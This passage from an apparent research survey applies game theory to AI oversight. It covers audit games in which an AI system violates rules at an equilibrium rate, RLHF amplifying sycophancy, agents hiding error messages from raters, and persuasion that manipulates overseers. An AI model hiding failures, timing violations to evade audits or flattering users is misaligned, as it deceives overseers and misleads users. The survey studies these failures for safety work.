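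In this example, the framing used by R's advocate leads the judge to pick the plan with the higher average, but the same framing can also help the worse plan. Suppose plan Q gives +10 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 4.5, while S gives a certain 5. With a reference point of 0, the judge values Q at 2.2 and S at 4.1 and picks S. With a reference point of 10, the judge values Q at −8.4 and S at −9.3 and picks Q. Tversky and Kahneman describe how people facing a sure loss often prefer to risk a larger one. A high reference point therefore helps the advocate of the gamble whether or not the gamble is the better plan.

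If both debaters try to set the reference point, the outcome depends on how the judge handles competing frames, which prospect theory doesn't specify. Tversky and Kahneman say there is no formal theory of framing, only some knowledge of the rules that govern it. Different simple assumptions about the judge lead to different outcomes.

If the judge keeps the last frame they heard, the last speaker wins, and the bias acts like any other order effect.

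If the judge averages the two frames, the advocate for S wins the original debate. The average of 0 and 10 is 5, and at that reference point R is worth −3.8 and S is worth 0. The judge picks R only if the reference point falls between about 8.1 and 17, so an advocate for R who names 10 against an opponent who names 0 needs more than 81% of the judge's attention. Exaggeration doesn't help much either. At a reference point of 20, both plans look like heavy losses and S is again slightly ahead, at −24.4 against −24.6.

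If debaters can name any reference point, this averaging game has no equilibrium in which each sticks to one number. Whatever number the advocate for S names, the advocate for R can reply with one that brings the average into the range where R wins, and the advocate for S can then change numbers to move it out again. Because that range is narrow, the advocate for S can do well by being unpredictable. In training, this could produce debaters that keep changing their reference points.

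A judge who hears both frames might also notice that the verdict depends on the framing, and compare the plans another way, for example by their average outcomes. An opponent would then be useful even without new evidence. But in a debate with a fixed number of turns, each turn spent on framing leaves one fewer for facts about the plans.

### When the overseer is a player

So far, the judge's preferences have affected the game only through the verdict. The debaters' own preferences would make no difference in a debate that pays a fixed reward for winning and a fixed penalty for losing. Phade and Anantharam (2017), in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, note that people whose preferences follow cumulative prospect theory always prefer to move probability from a worse outcome to a better one. With only two outcomes and a fixed reference point, a debater with these preferences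 would maximise the chance of winning, like any other debater.

When a human with these preferences is one of the players, such as an overseer who decides whether to inspect an AI system's work, equilibrium needs a definition that doesn't assume expected utility. Keskin (2016) gives one in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*. Each player has beliefs about how likely the others are to take each action, so each of the player's own actions is a gamble. The beliefs are in equilibrium if they give positive probability only to actions with the highest prospect-theory value for the player who takes them. Keskin proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium. The equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same as under expected utility, because no one faces a gamble when every player's action is certain.

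Suppose an overseer can audit a piece of work at a cost of 1. An audit catches any violation before it does harm, while an undetected failure costs 20. The overseer's payoffs are

| | System complies | System violates |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | −1 | −1 |
| No audit | 0 | −20 |

The system gains from violating the rules if nobody looks and loses if the overseer catches it. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always audits, the system complies and the audits are wasted, but if the overseer stops, the system violates the rules. Phade and Anantharam show that when the reference points are fixed, a game of this type has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players' actions are uncertain.

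The system's violation rate q has to make the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Otherwise, the overseer would do one or the other every time. For an overseer who minimises expected cost, this means 20q = 1, so the violation rate is 5%. For an overseer with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0, it means

2.25 × w(q) × 20^0.88 = 2.25 × 1^0.88

which gives w(q) = 0.072 and a violation rate of about 2.5%. Loss aversion cancels out because both sides of the equation are losses. The two remaining features pull in opposite directions. Diminishing sensitivity makes a loss of 20 feel less than 20 times as bad as a loss of 1, and would on its own raise the violation rate to 7.2%. The overweighting of small probabilities then brings it down to 2.5%.

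In this equilibrium, a more fearful overseer does not audit more often, because the audit rate depends only on the system's payoffs. If the system gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 when caught, it is indifferent between violating and complying at an audit rate of 25%, whichever overseer it faces. The overseer's fear lowers the violation rate, because fewer violations would be enough to make this overseer audit everything. This assumes that the system has learned how the overseer reacts to risk. A system that violated rules by accident would not adjust its rate.

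The equilibrium also depends on the overseer's reference point. Suppose the overseer has budgeted for an audit and treats its cost as normal. Skipping the audit then brings a gain of 1 if there is no violation and a loss of 19 if there is one. Loss aversion no longer cancels out, and the equilibrium violation rate falls to about 0.7%. For an overseer who minimizes expected cost, the rate stays at 5%.

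### Risks learned from description and from experience

The 1992 parameters come from choices in which the experimenters stated the probabilities, but an overseer may instead learn about failures by watching a system over time. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning. People who read a description of a gamble tended to choose as if they overweighted its rare outcome, while people who learned about the same gamble by sampling from it tended to choose as if they underweighted that outcome. Later replications have found the same gap, though its size varies by task.

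Small samples are part of the explanation. If the violation rate is 5%, an overseer who has seen 20 unaudited cases has a 36% chance of having seen no violations. At a rate of 2.5%, the chance is 60%, so most such overseers would have no direct experience of the violations that audits are meant to prevent.

Underweighting would instead raise the violation rate in the audit game. An overseer who counts failures at half their true frequency, but otherwise minimises expected cost, becomes willing to audit only when the violation rate reaches 10%. For an overseer who reads about the risk, the estimated threshold is 2.5%. These figures are rough, but they mean that prospect theory alone can't establish whether human overseers are too cautious or too relaxed, because that depends on how they learn about the risk.

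The weighting formula is also least reliable for the rarest events. It gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss a weight about 17 times that probability, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

A debate mostly gives the judge descriptions of risks, which favours the side that warns of a rare disaster. The other side can respond by presenting individual cases. In the debate over plans R and S, the advocate for R could take the judge through 20 past uses of the plan instead of stating the 1% risk. If those cases are a fair sample, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the disaster. The opponent can still state the true probability, but no experiment described here tests which presentation the judge would give more weight.

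### Randomising, coordinating and learning

In expected utility theory, a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between either action and a coin flip that chooses between them. So it usually doesn't matter whether an equilibrium describes players who actually randomise or players who are only uncertain about what the others will do. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) shows that these two cases can have different equilibria when players follow cumulative prospect theory.

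Phade and Anantharam give the example of Alice, who can choose a 34% chance of $20,000 or a 17% chance of $30,000. With the prospect-theory preferences they give her, she values the first option at 969 and the second at 932. But she values a lottery that picks the first option 16 times out of 17, and the second otherwise, at 1,023, because it adds a 1% chance of $30,000, which she overweights. If the lottery selects the second option, she will want to switch to the first. To benefit from randomising, she therefore has to commit to the result, for example by letting a device act for her without consulting her again. Phade and Anantharam call such a plan a black-box strategy.

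An overseer who lets a computer select which cases to audit is using a black-box strategy. At the 2.5% violation rate, the overseer in the audit game values both constant auditing and no auditing at −2.25. By this reference's own calculation, committing to audit a random 25% of cases is worth less, about −2.4, while committing to audit 94% is worth more, about −2.2. The 94% commitment is worth more because this overseer gives extra weight to the change from a certain audit cost to a probable one. The weight on that cost falls from 100% to about 82%, while an expected-cost minimiser would lower it only to 94%. The overseer's best commitment is always either no audits or audits of more than 90% of cases, so if the system is indifferent only at an audit rate of 25%, no equilibrium in black-box strategies exists.

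Phade and Anantharam give another two-player game with the same result, so the problem isn't limited to audits. They also prove that an equilibrium always exists if players can be uncertain about which black-box strategy the others have chosen. In the audit game, the system would be unsure whether it faced an overseer who never audits or one who almost always does. The organisation would therefore have to impose a fixed rate of random audits, since this overseer wouldn't choose it.

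A related concept is correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. Under expected utility, any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set of equilibria has no gaps. Phade and Anantharam show that this remains true under prospect theory for games with two players, two actions each and fixed reference points. In larger games, the set can split into separate pieces.

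The shape of the set of equilibria affects whether players reach an equilibrium through repeated play. Suppose players who maximize expected utility forecast each other's actions with calibrated probabilities, so that an action forecast at 30% happens about 30% of the time, and always choose their best response. Their long-run pattern of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Phade and Anantharam, 2018) gives a game in which players with prospect-theory preferences follow the same procedure but don't approach the equilibria that Keskin defined. They approach a larger set, in which the mediator can send messages other than a recommended action.

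Phade and Anantharam also study no-regret learning, in which a player eventually has no reason to wish they had replaced every use of one action with another. A player can achieve this under expected utility whatever the others do, but under prospect theory no learning strategy guarantees it in some games. A human who keeps adjusting to an AI system may therefore have no reliable way to avoid regret, even with unlimited time.

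All these theorems come from general game theory, and none is about AI oversight. Waldner and colleagues come closer to that setting by simulating repeated games between AI agents that maximise expected reward and players with prospect-theory preferences. Some of these players know the payoffs from the start, and others learn them by trial and error. Some results were hard to distinguish from the standard case, some showed the anomalies that theory predicts, and some were unexpected. Waldner and colleagues present the model as an early framework for comparison rather than a prediction of how humans and AI systems will behave. The simulated humans are programmed to follow prospect-theory formulas, so their behaviour isn't evidence about real overseers.

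### Persuading someone who is sensitive to risk

The closest models for consultancy are again those of persuasion. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) models receivers who update correctly on evidence, unlike those in the previous section, but who don't value their options by a simple average over the possible states. Prospect theory is one of several cases the model covers.

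A sender never needs more messages than there are actions if the receiver maximizes expected utility. If two messages both lead the receiver to approve a plan, the sender can replace them with one, and the receiver will still approve. Anunrojwong and colleagues give an example where this fails for a receiver who does not maximize expected utility. There are four equally likely states, and the receiver acts only if one of the first three has a probability of at least two-thirds. If one of those three is the true state, the sender names it. If the fourth is true, the sender names one of the first three at random. Each message leaves the receiver 75% confident in the named state, so the receiver always acts, even in the fourth state, where acting is a mistake.

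If the sender merged these three messages into a general recommendation, the receiver would again assign a 25% probability to each state and would refuse. With only two messages available, the receiver acts at most 37.5% of the time. No sender could get an expected-utility receiver to act every time if that receiver would refuse without further information. A consultant who wants approval can therefore get it by giving a specific reason, even when a general endorsement would fail.

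Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, analyses a receiver who looks only at the average of the worst outcomes, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. Here too, messages that lead to the same action can't always be merged. Suppose an overseer approves a plan if the worst half of its outcomes average at least 3.5. After one message, the overseer knows the plan gives 4 for certain and approves it. After another, the overseer knows it gives 10 with 75% probability and 0 with 25%. The worst half then consists equally of 0s and 10s, which average 5, so the overseer approves it again. If the two situations are equally likely and the sender uses the same message for both, the worst half is one quarter 0s and three quarters 4s. Its average is 3, so the overseer rejects the plan.

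Chen shows that a sender can still use linear programming to find the best set of messages efficiently when the number of states is manageable. Each message must specify both an action and the part of the risk calculation that supports it. An overseer's sensitivity to the worst cases therefore doesn't by itself make manipulation hard to plan. For a broader class of risk preferences, however, the problem becomes NP-hard if a compact rule describes the receiver's preferences instead of an explicit list.

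In both models, the receiver's attitude to risk stays fixed. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) lets information change it, so the sender can try to make the receiver more or less cautious. This is similar to a debater trying to move the reference point, but the receiver in Liu's model revises their preferences only in ways that keep their risk assessments consistent over time. A judge who switches from S to R after hearing the same outcomes described differently does not meet this condition.

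These persuasion models come from economics and operations research. Anunrojwong and colleagues apply theirs to customers deciding whether to join a queue, and Liu applies his to reinsurance. Chen mentions a regulator evaluating the release of an AI model to motivate his theory, but does not apply the theory to that case. The models assume that the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages and that the receiver knows this rule. A trained policy fixes such a rule, but a judge would rarely know it.

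The sender in these models also has no opponent. In the four-state example, an opposing debater who could prove that the fourth state was true would stop the receiver from acting on the false message. When a message is accurate but its frame is misleading, as in the advocate's case for plan Q, the opponent has nothing to disprove and must contest the frame instead.

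## How raters' biases shape the policy that human feedback selects

RLHF has no opposing debater to contest a misleading answer, so a consistent bias in raters' choices can pass directly into the policy's behaviour. One well-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated or implied belief even though that belief is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when raters' preference for answers that agree with the user makes a policy agree more often than it did before training.

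### From a preference to a policy

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The model can agree or correct them, and raters who compare the two answers pick the agreeing one 62% of the time. Statisticians call the reward model's formula, given earlier, the Bradley-Terry model. Running it backwards gives the difference in scores that explains the raters' choices:

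reward gap = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5

The reward gap between two answers is therefore the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other.

A policy that did nothing except maximise this reward would always agree. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y) / π_base(y)) over the responses y that the new policy π produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

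average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

where β is the optimisation strength. A higher β means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). If the base policy agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, the results are:

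| Optimisation strength β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 8 | 55 | 96% |

At strength 4, the policy agrees more often than raters preferred agreement in the first place.

In the small debate game, a bias had no effect on the equilibrium until the honest side's success rate fell below 50%. In human-feedback training, agreement still falls if raters prefer the correction more than 50% of the time and rises if they prefer it less, but a bias against the correction leaves agreement higher in both cases. If raters prefer the correction 80% of the time, training at strength 2 cuts agreement from 30% to 3%. If a bias lowers that rate to 60%, the same training cuts agreement only to 16%.

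### When optimisation increases agreement

Real answers vary, and some agreeing answers score better than others. Shapira and colleagues' main theorem covers this case. Let g be any measure of a response's behaviour, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's responses. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger exponential weights. In the example at strength 2, the covariance is 0.36 and Z is 1.52, which gives the increase of 24 percentage points from 30% to 54%.

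For a yes-or-no behaviour with base probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between responses that show the behaviour and responses that don't. If the base policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a model that is confident of the facts drifts little unless the strength is high. A base policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at strength 4, but about 60% at strength 10.

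When β is small, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the theorem reduces to a mean-gap condition, under which agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. This condition is easy to measure but can be wrong when optimisation is stronger. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 0, nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4, and the tenth endorses something dangerous and has a reward of −4.6. The average for agreeing answers is −0.1, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. Once β exceeds about 0.1, optimisation increases agreement instead, from 30% to 46% at β = 2, because the policy stops giving the dangerous answers and gives the milder agreeing ones more often. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few corrections have such high rewards that strong optimisation reduces agreement even though weak optimisation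 increases it.

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this multiplies the probability of each response by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of base responses that score no higher. With ten samples, a response at the 90th percentile of reward becomes almost four times as likely, and a median response becomes about fifty times less likely. The change in any behaviour is again a covariance, this time between the behaviour and U^(N−1).

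Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly above every correction, the best of four samples would agree 76% of the time and the best of sixteen more than 99% of the time. A slight preference can therefore have as much effect as a strong one if the reward model applies it consistently. In practice, rewards also vary for other reasons, so the effect depends on how large the gap is relative to that variation.

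### Which biases in the ratings reach the reward

Only raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues summarise these mixed pairs with one number, the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, this number equals the mean reward gap.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. In the example with the dangerous answers, rewards of 0.4 and −4.6 mean that raters prefer a mild agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are negative because the dangerous answers, though rare, almost always lose. An auditor who only counted wins would therefore predict the wrong sign for the mean gap, but in this example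 would correctly predict what happens under strong optimisation.

Real preferences seldom fit the model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is still at least

average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error, in probability, on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose the average log-odds are 0.5 and the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%. With an average error of 5 percentage points, the gap is at least 0.19. With an error of 8 points, the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward model favours agreement at all.

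This bias favours whichever stance the user takes. Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a user who blames a tax for unemployment, and also one that agrees with a user who credits the same tax with creating jobs. A dataset with equal numbers of each kind of user would still train the reward model to score agreement highly. Balancing the data this way therefore doesn't cancel the bias, whereas randomising the speaking order in debate can cancel an order effect.

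Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. Agreement can seem kinder and more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Alternatively, the rater may share the user's false belief and prefer the answer that confirms it, which is confirmation bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they don't test this. It would matter for products with a thumbs-up button, where users rate replies to their own messages. OpenAI has linked sycophancy in a released model to short-term feedback.

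### The tilt in three open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

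The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and was similar for all three reward models. The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so the danger lies in the large minority where they scored agreement higher.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the rest. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

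These results support the part of the theory that links reward to behaviour. The experiments used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so the sampling test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. None of the experiments measured the raters' own preferences, so the link from human bias to reward remains untested. The reward models may also have responded to differences in style between the two sets of answers, since instructions to support the user could produce warmer or more confident prose. Some prompts don't contain a false belief, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

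### A penalty on agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the 62% example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30% from 54% or 76%.

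The penalty therefore leaves the base policy's original sycophancy in place but changes as little else as possible. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, it yields the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, so most of what the policy learned about clarity or tone survives. Shapira and colleagues also derive a version that uses one penalty for all prompts and limits agreement on average, which avoids the heavy computation of a separate penalty for every prompt.

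They didn't test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar correction reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implicit agreement. Training against an imperfect detector could produce a policy that endorses false beliefs in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know this. That is feasible for trivia, but much harder for the questions scalable oversight is meant to address.

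### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also favour a bad result because they can't see what went wrong. Software agents run commands and read web pages that the rater never looks at. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two pieces of work by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. They show that RLHF therefore selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average, given unlimited comparisons and provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened.

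In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads the log, and the agent can redirect error messages away from the log. To illustrate with made-up values, the installation succeeds half the time and is worth 10 if it does. A failure that the user can see is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user discovers it later. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. If a hidden failure leaves the log empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent failed or never tried.

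An agent that reports errors has an average true value of 2.5, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides errors has a true value of only 2. But if the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, an empty log seems worth −0.6 and the agent that hides errors seems worth 4.7, so RLHF selects that agent. Honest reporting would look better only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 83%, and automation bias lowers the rater's estimate.

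Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, counting only the cases where it does look better. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher overestimation error and its work looks better overall.

A suspicious rater can lead RLHF to select an agent that reports too much. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can instead print a long report, which reduces that value by 2 because the rater has to spend time reading it. If the rater thinks there is only a 50% chance that an empty log means success, quiet work seems worth 5 and the long report seems worth 8. RLHF selects the long report, although quiet work is actually worth 2 more. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.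 The policy reduces the underestimation error, which is the average amount by which its work looks worse than it is, but it also reduces the true value.

Their central theorem says that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the rater, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

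apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so raters must overestimate the selected policy more than the optimal one, underestimate it less, or both.

The two examples show why telling raters to be more sceptical in general won't solve the problem, because more suspicion discourages hidden errors but encourages needless reports. A rater who knew exactly which policy had produced the work, and reasoned perfectly, would have no reason to misjudge the policy's average value, because they would know what an empty log from that policy meant. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

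A more practical option is to build the rater's beliefs into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation tasks with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal action in all four, and the corrected method led to the best action in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the right values.

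Feedback can be ambiguous in this way even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs perfectly. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and the rater always assumes a 20% chance that it was. The ratings then reveal only a weighted average of the value of success with errors visible and the value of success with errors hidden. An average of 10 could mean that both are worth 10, or that success is worth 0 with errors visible and 50 with errors hidden. Training with a reward model that used the second pair of values would teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

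These results assume that raters choose by expected value, with some random noise. Raters who judge outcomes against a reference point and weight probabilities as prospect theory describes would need a different model, and some training losses use one. The experiments used simulated raters in very small tasks, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real raters reward concealment.

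### Preferences that go round in a circle

A reward model gives every answer a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a serious limitation, because real preferences may form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

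Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Training becomes a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. The two payoffs add up to 1, and no policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

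Biases can themselves create a cycle in raters' preferences. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer, a long one and a flattering one, two at a time. They prefer the accurate answer to the long one 60–40 because they notice padding next to a concise answer. They prefer the long answer to the flattering one 60–40 because it looks more thorough. But they prefer the flattering answer to the accurate one 70–30 because flattery is more pleasant than a blunt correction.

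No single answer is an equilibrium in this game, because each one loses most of its comparisons with one of the others. In equilibrium, the policy gives the accurate answer 25% of the time, the flattering one 25% and the long one 50%. Each answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture. The accurate answer, for example, wins 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%.

Surprisingly, a stronger bias toward flattery makes the equilibrium policy flatter less often. If flattery beat accuracy 80–20 instead of 70–30, the share of flattering answers would fall to 20% and the share of long ones would rise to 60%, because long answers beat flattery. If training for raters weakened the bias so that flattery won only 55–45, the flattering and accurate shares would each rise to 40%. Flattery disappears only when accuracy beats it more than half the time. Accuracy then beats both rivals, and the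 equilibrium policy plays it every time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one answer beats every other in direct comparisons, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. If three answers beat each other in a cycle, the policy must mix all three. For the policy to settle on the accurate answer, raters must therefore prefer it to the best misleading alternative more than half the time. The same condition must hold for honesty to be the equilibrium strategy in the small debate game.

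By contrast, the fitted scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data, as Munos and colleagues prove. The highest-scoring answer therefore depends on which answers the developers collected. If the three kinds in the cycle above are equally common, the flattering answer wins 53% on average, the long one 50% and the accurate one 47%, so a policy that maximised this reward would always flatter. If 60% of the training answers were long and 20% were of each other kind, the accurate answer would have the highest average, at 52%.

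This can also make repeated training unstable. If developers collect new comparisons of answers from a policy that mostly flatters, the next reward model scores long answers highest. If the policy mostly writes long answers, the next reward model scores accurate answers highest, and if the policy is mostly accurate, training leads back to flattery. Developers might see each round as an improvement, since raters prefer each new policy to the one before.

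A reward model can score a long answer above an accurate one even when raters prefer the accurate answer in every direct comparison. Suppose raters prefer the accurate answer 51–49 over both a long answer and a flattering one, and prefer the long answer 60–40 over the flattering one. With equal numbers of each answer, the reward model gives the long answer the highest score, because it wins 53% of the time on average, against 51% for the accurate one. The preference game selects the accurate answer instead.

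Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture can represent a diverse population better than a single answer. Their case is strongest when people want different things. In the cycle above, however, the preference for flattery is an error, and the equilibrium policy flatters one user in four. If the only choice is between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and raters prefer agreement 62% of the time, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always agrees. Preference games remove the distortions caused by reducing preferences to a single score, but they keep any bias in the comparisons.

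### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

In a cycle, a policy that keeps training against its latest version can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to

μ(y) × exp(win rate of y against the policy / τ)

where μ is the reference policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate in place of the reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

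Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the final policy approaches the equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would take a lot of storage for large language models. The proof covers policies that list a separate probability for every response, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a neural network. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops another method that aims to make the final policy converge, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to image generators.

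In a test on text summaries, the version of Nash-MD that stayed closest to self-play beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons, and pure self-play was about level with it. A model trained only against the initial model won just 15% of comparisons with the baseline. Munos and colleagues caution that the methods relied on different learned models, so the test doesn't establish which approach is better. The judge was PaLM 2, a language model, so the results also don't show how the method responds to human biases.

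### Raters who misreport on purpose

So far, the raters have reported what they think, even when they are wrong. But a rater who wants to influence the trained model may report preferences they don't hold. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters has their own reward function and can answer comparisons as if they had a different one. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a policy they like better by misreporting. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average value to the raters.

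Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. For one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. The rater shifts the policy in the direction they want by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value with k raters, however much data it has. The proof treats RLHF as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule does badly when all the other raters disagree with the one it follows, and the second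 when nobody likes either option.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer and how uncertain each estimate is. It takes the median across raters for every feature, then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. Under an added assumption about which policies are available, raters can gain less by lying as each supplies more comparisons. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but larger groups need more comparisons from each rater.

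A median limits the effect of exaggeration because it ignores how extreme the outliers are. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last rater claims 50, the mean rises to 12 and the median stays at 3. But if flattery has no real value and four of the five raters honestly value it at about 0.5, the median is also about 0.5, and the policy learns to flatter.

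The definition of strategyproofness compares a rater's reports with that rater's own preferences, so a rater who sincerely prefers flattery counts as truthful. A dishonest rater is a player in the game and may stop lying if lying no longer benefits them. A rater who misjudges isn't choosing to do so, so changing their incentives to report honestly doesn't remove the bias. It is part of the game's payoffs, like the biased judge's 40% in the small debate game.

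## Recursive protocols that tolerate some human error

Combining raters' answers cannot remove an error that all the raters share. Recursive oversight takes a different approach by having people judge the parts of an answer, which they may do correctly even when they would misjudge the whole. How well this works depends on which parts people see and who chooses them.

### From one question to a tree

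*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large software change. A second system reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer objects to a step that calls a library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

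As in the holiday debate, the two systems follow only one branch of a much larger tree of possible disputes. The original question is the root, and the leaves are questions narrow enough for a person to answer directly. Mathematical work compares a debate with a procedure, usually called M, that explores every branch and in which a person answers the question at every leaf. M would take far too long to run, so the aim is to prove that skilled debaters reach the same answer as M while a person answers only a few questions.

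These proofs treat the person as an oracle that answers any question it receives. They don't show that M's answers are true. If people get the leaves wrong, even a perfect debate protocol reproduces the resulting mistakes.

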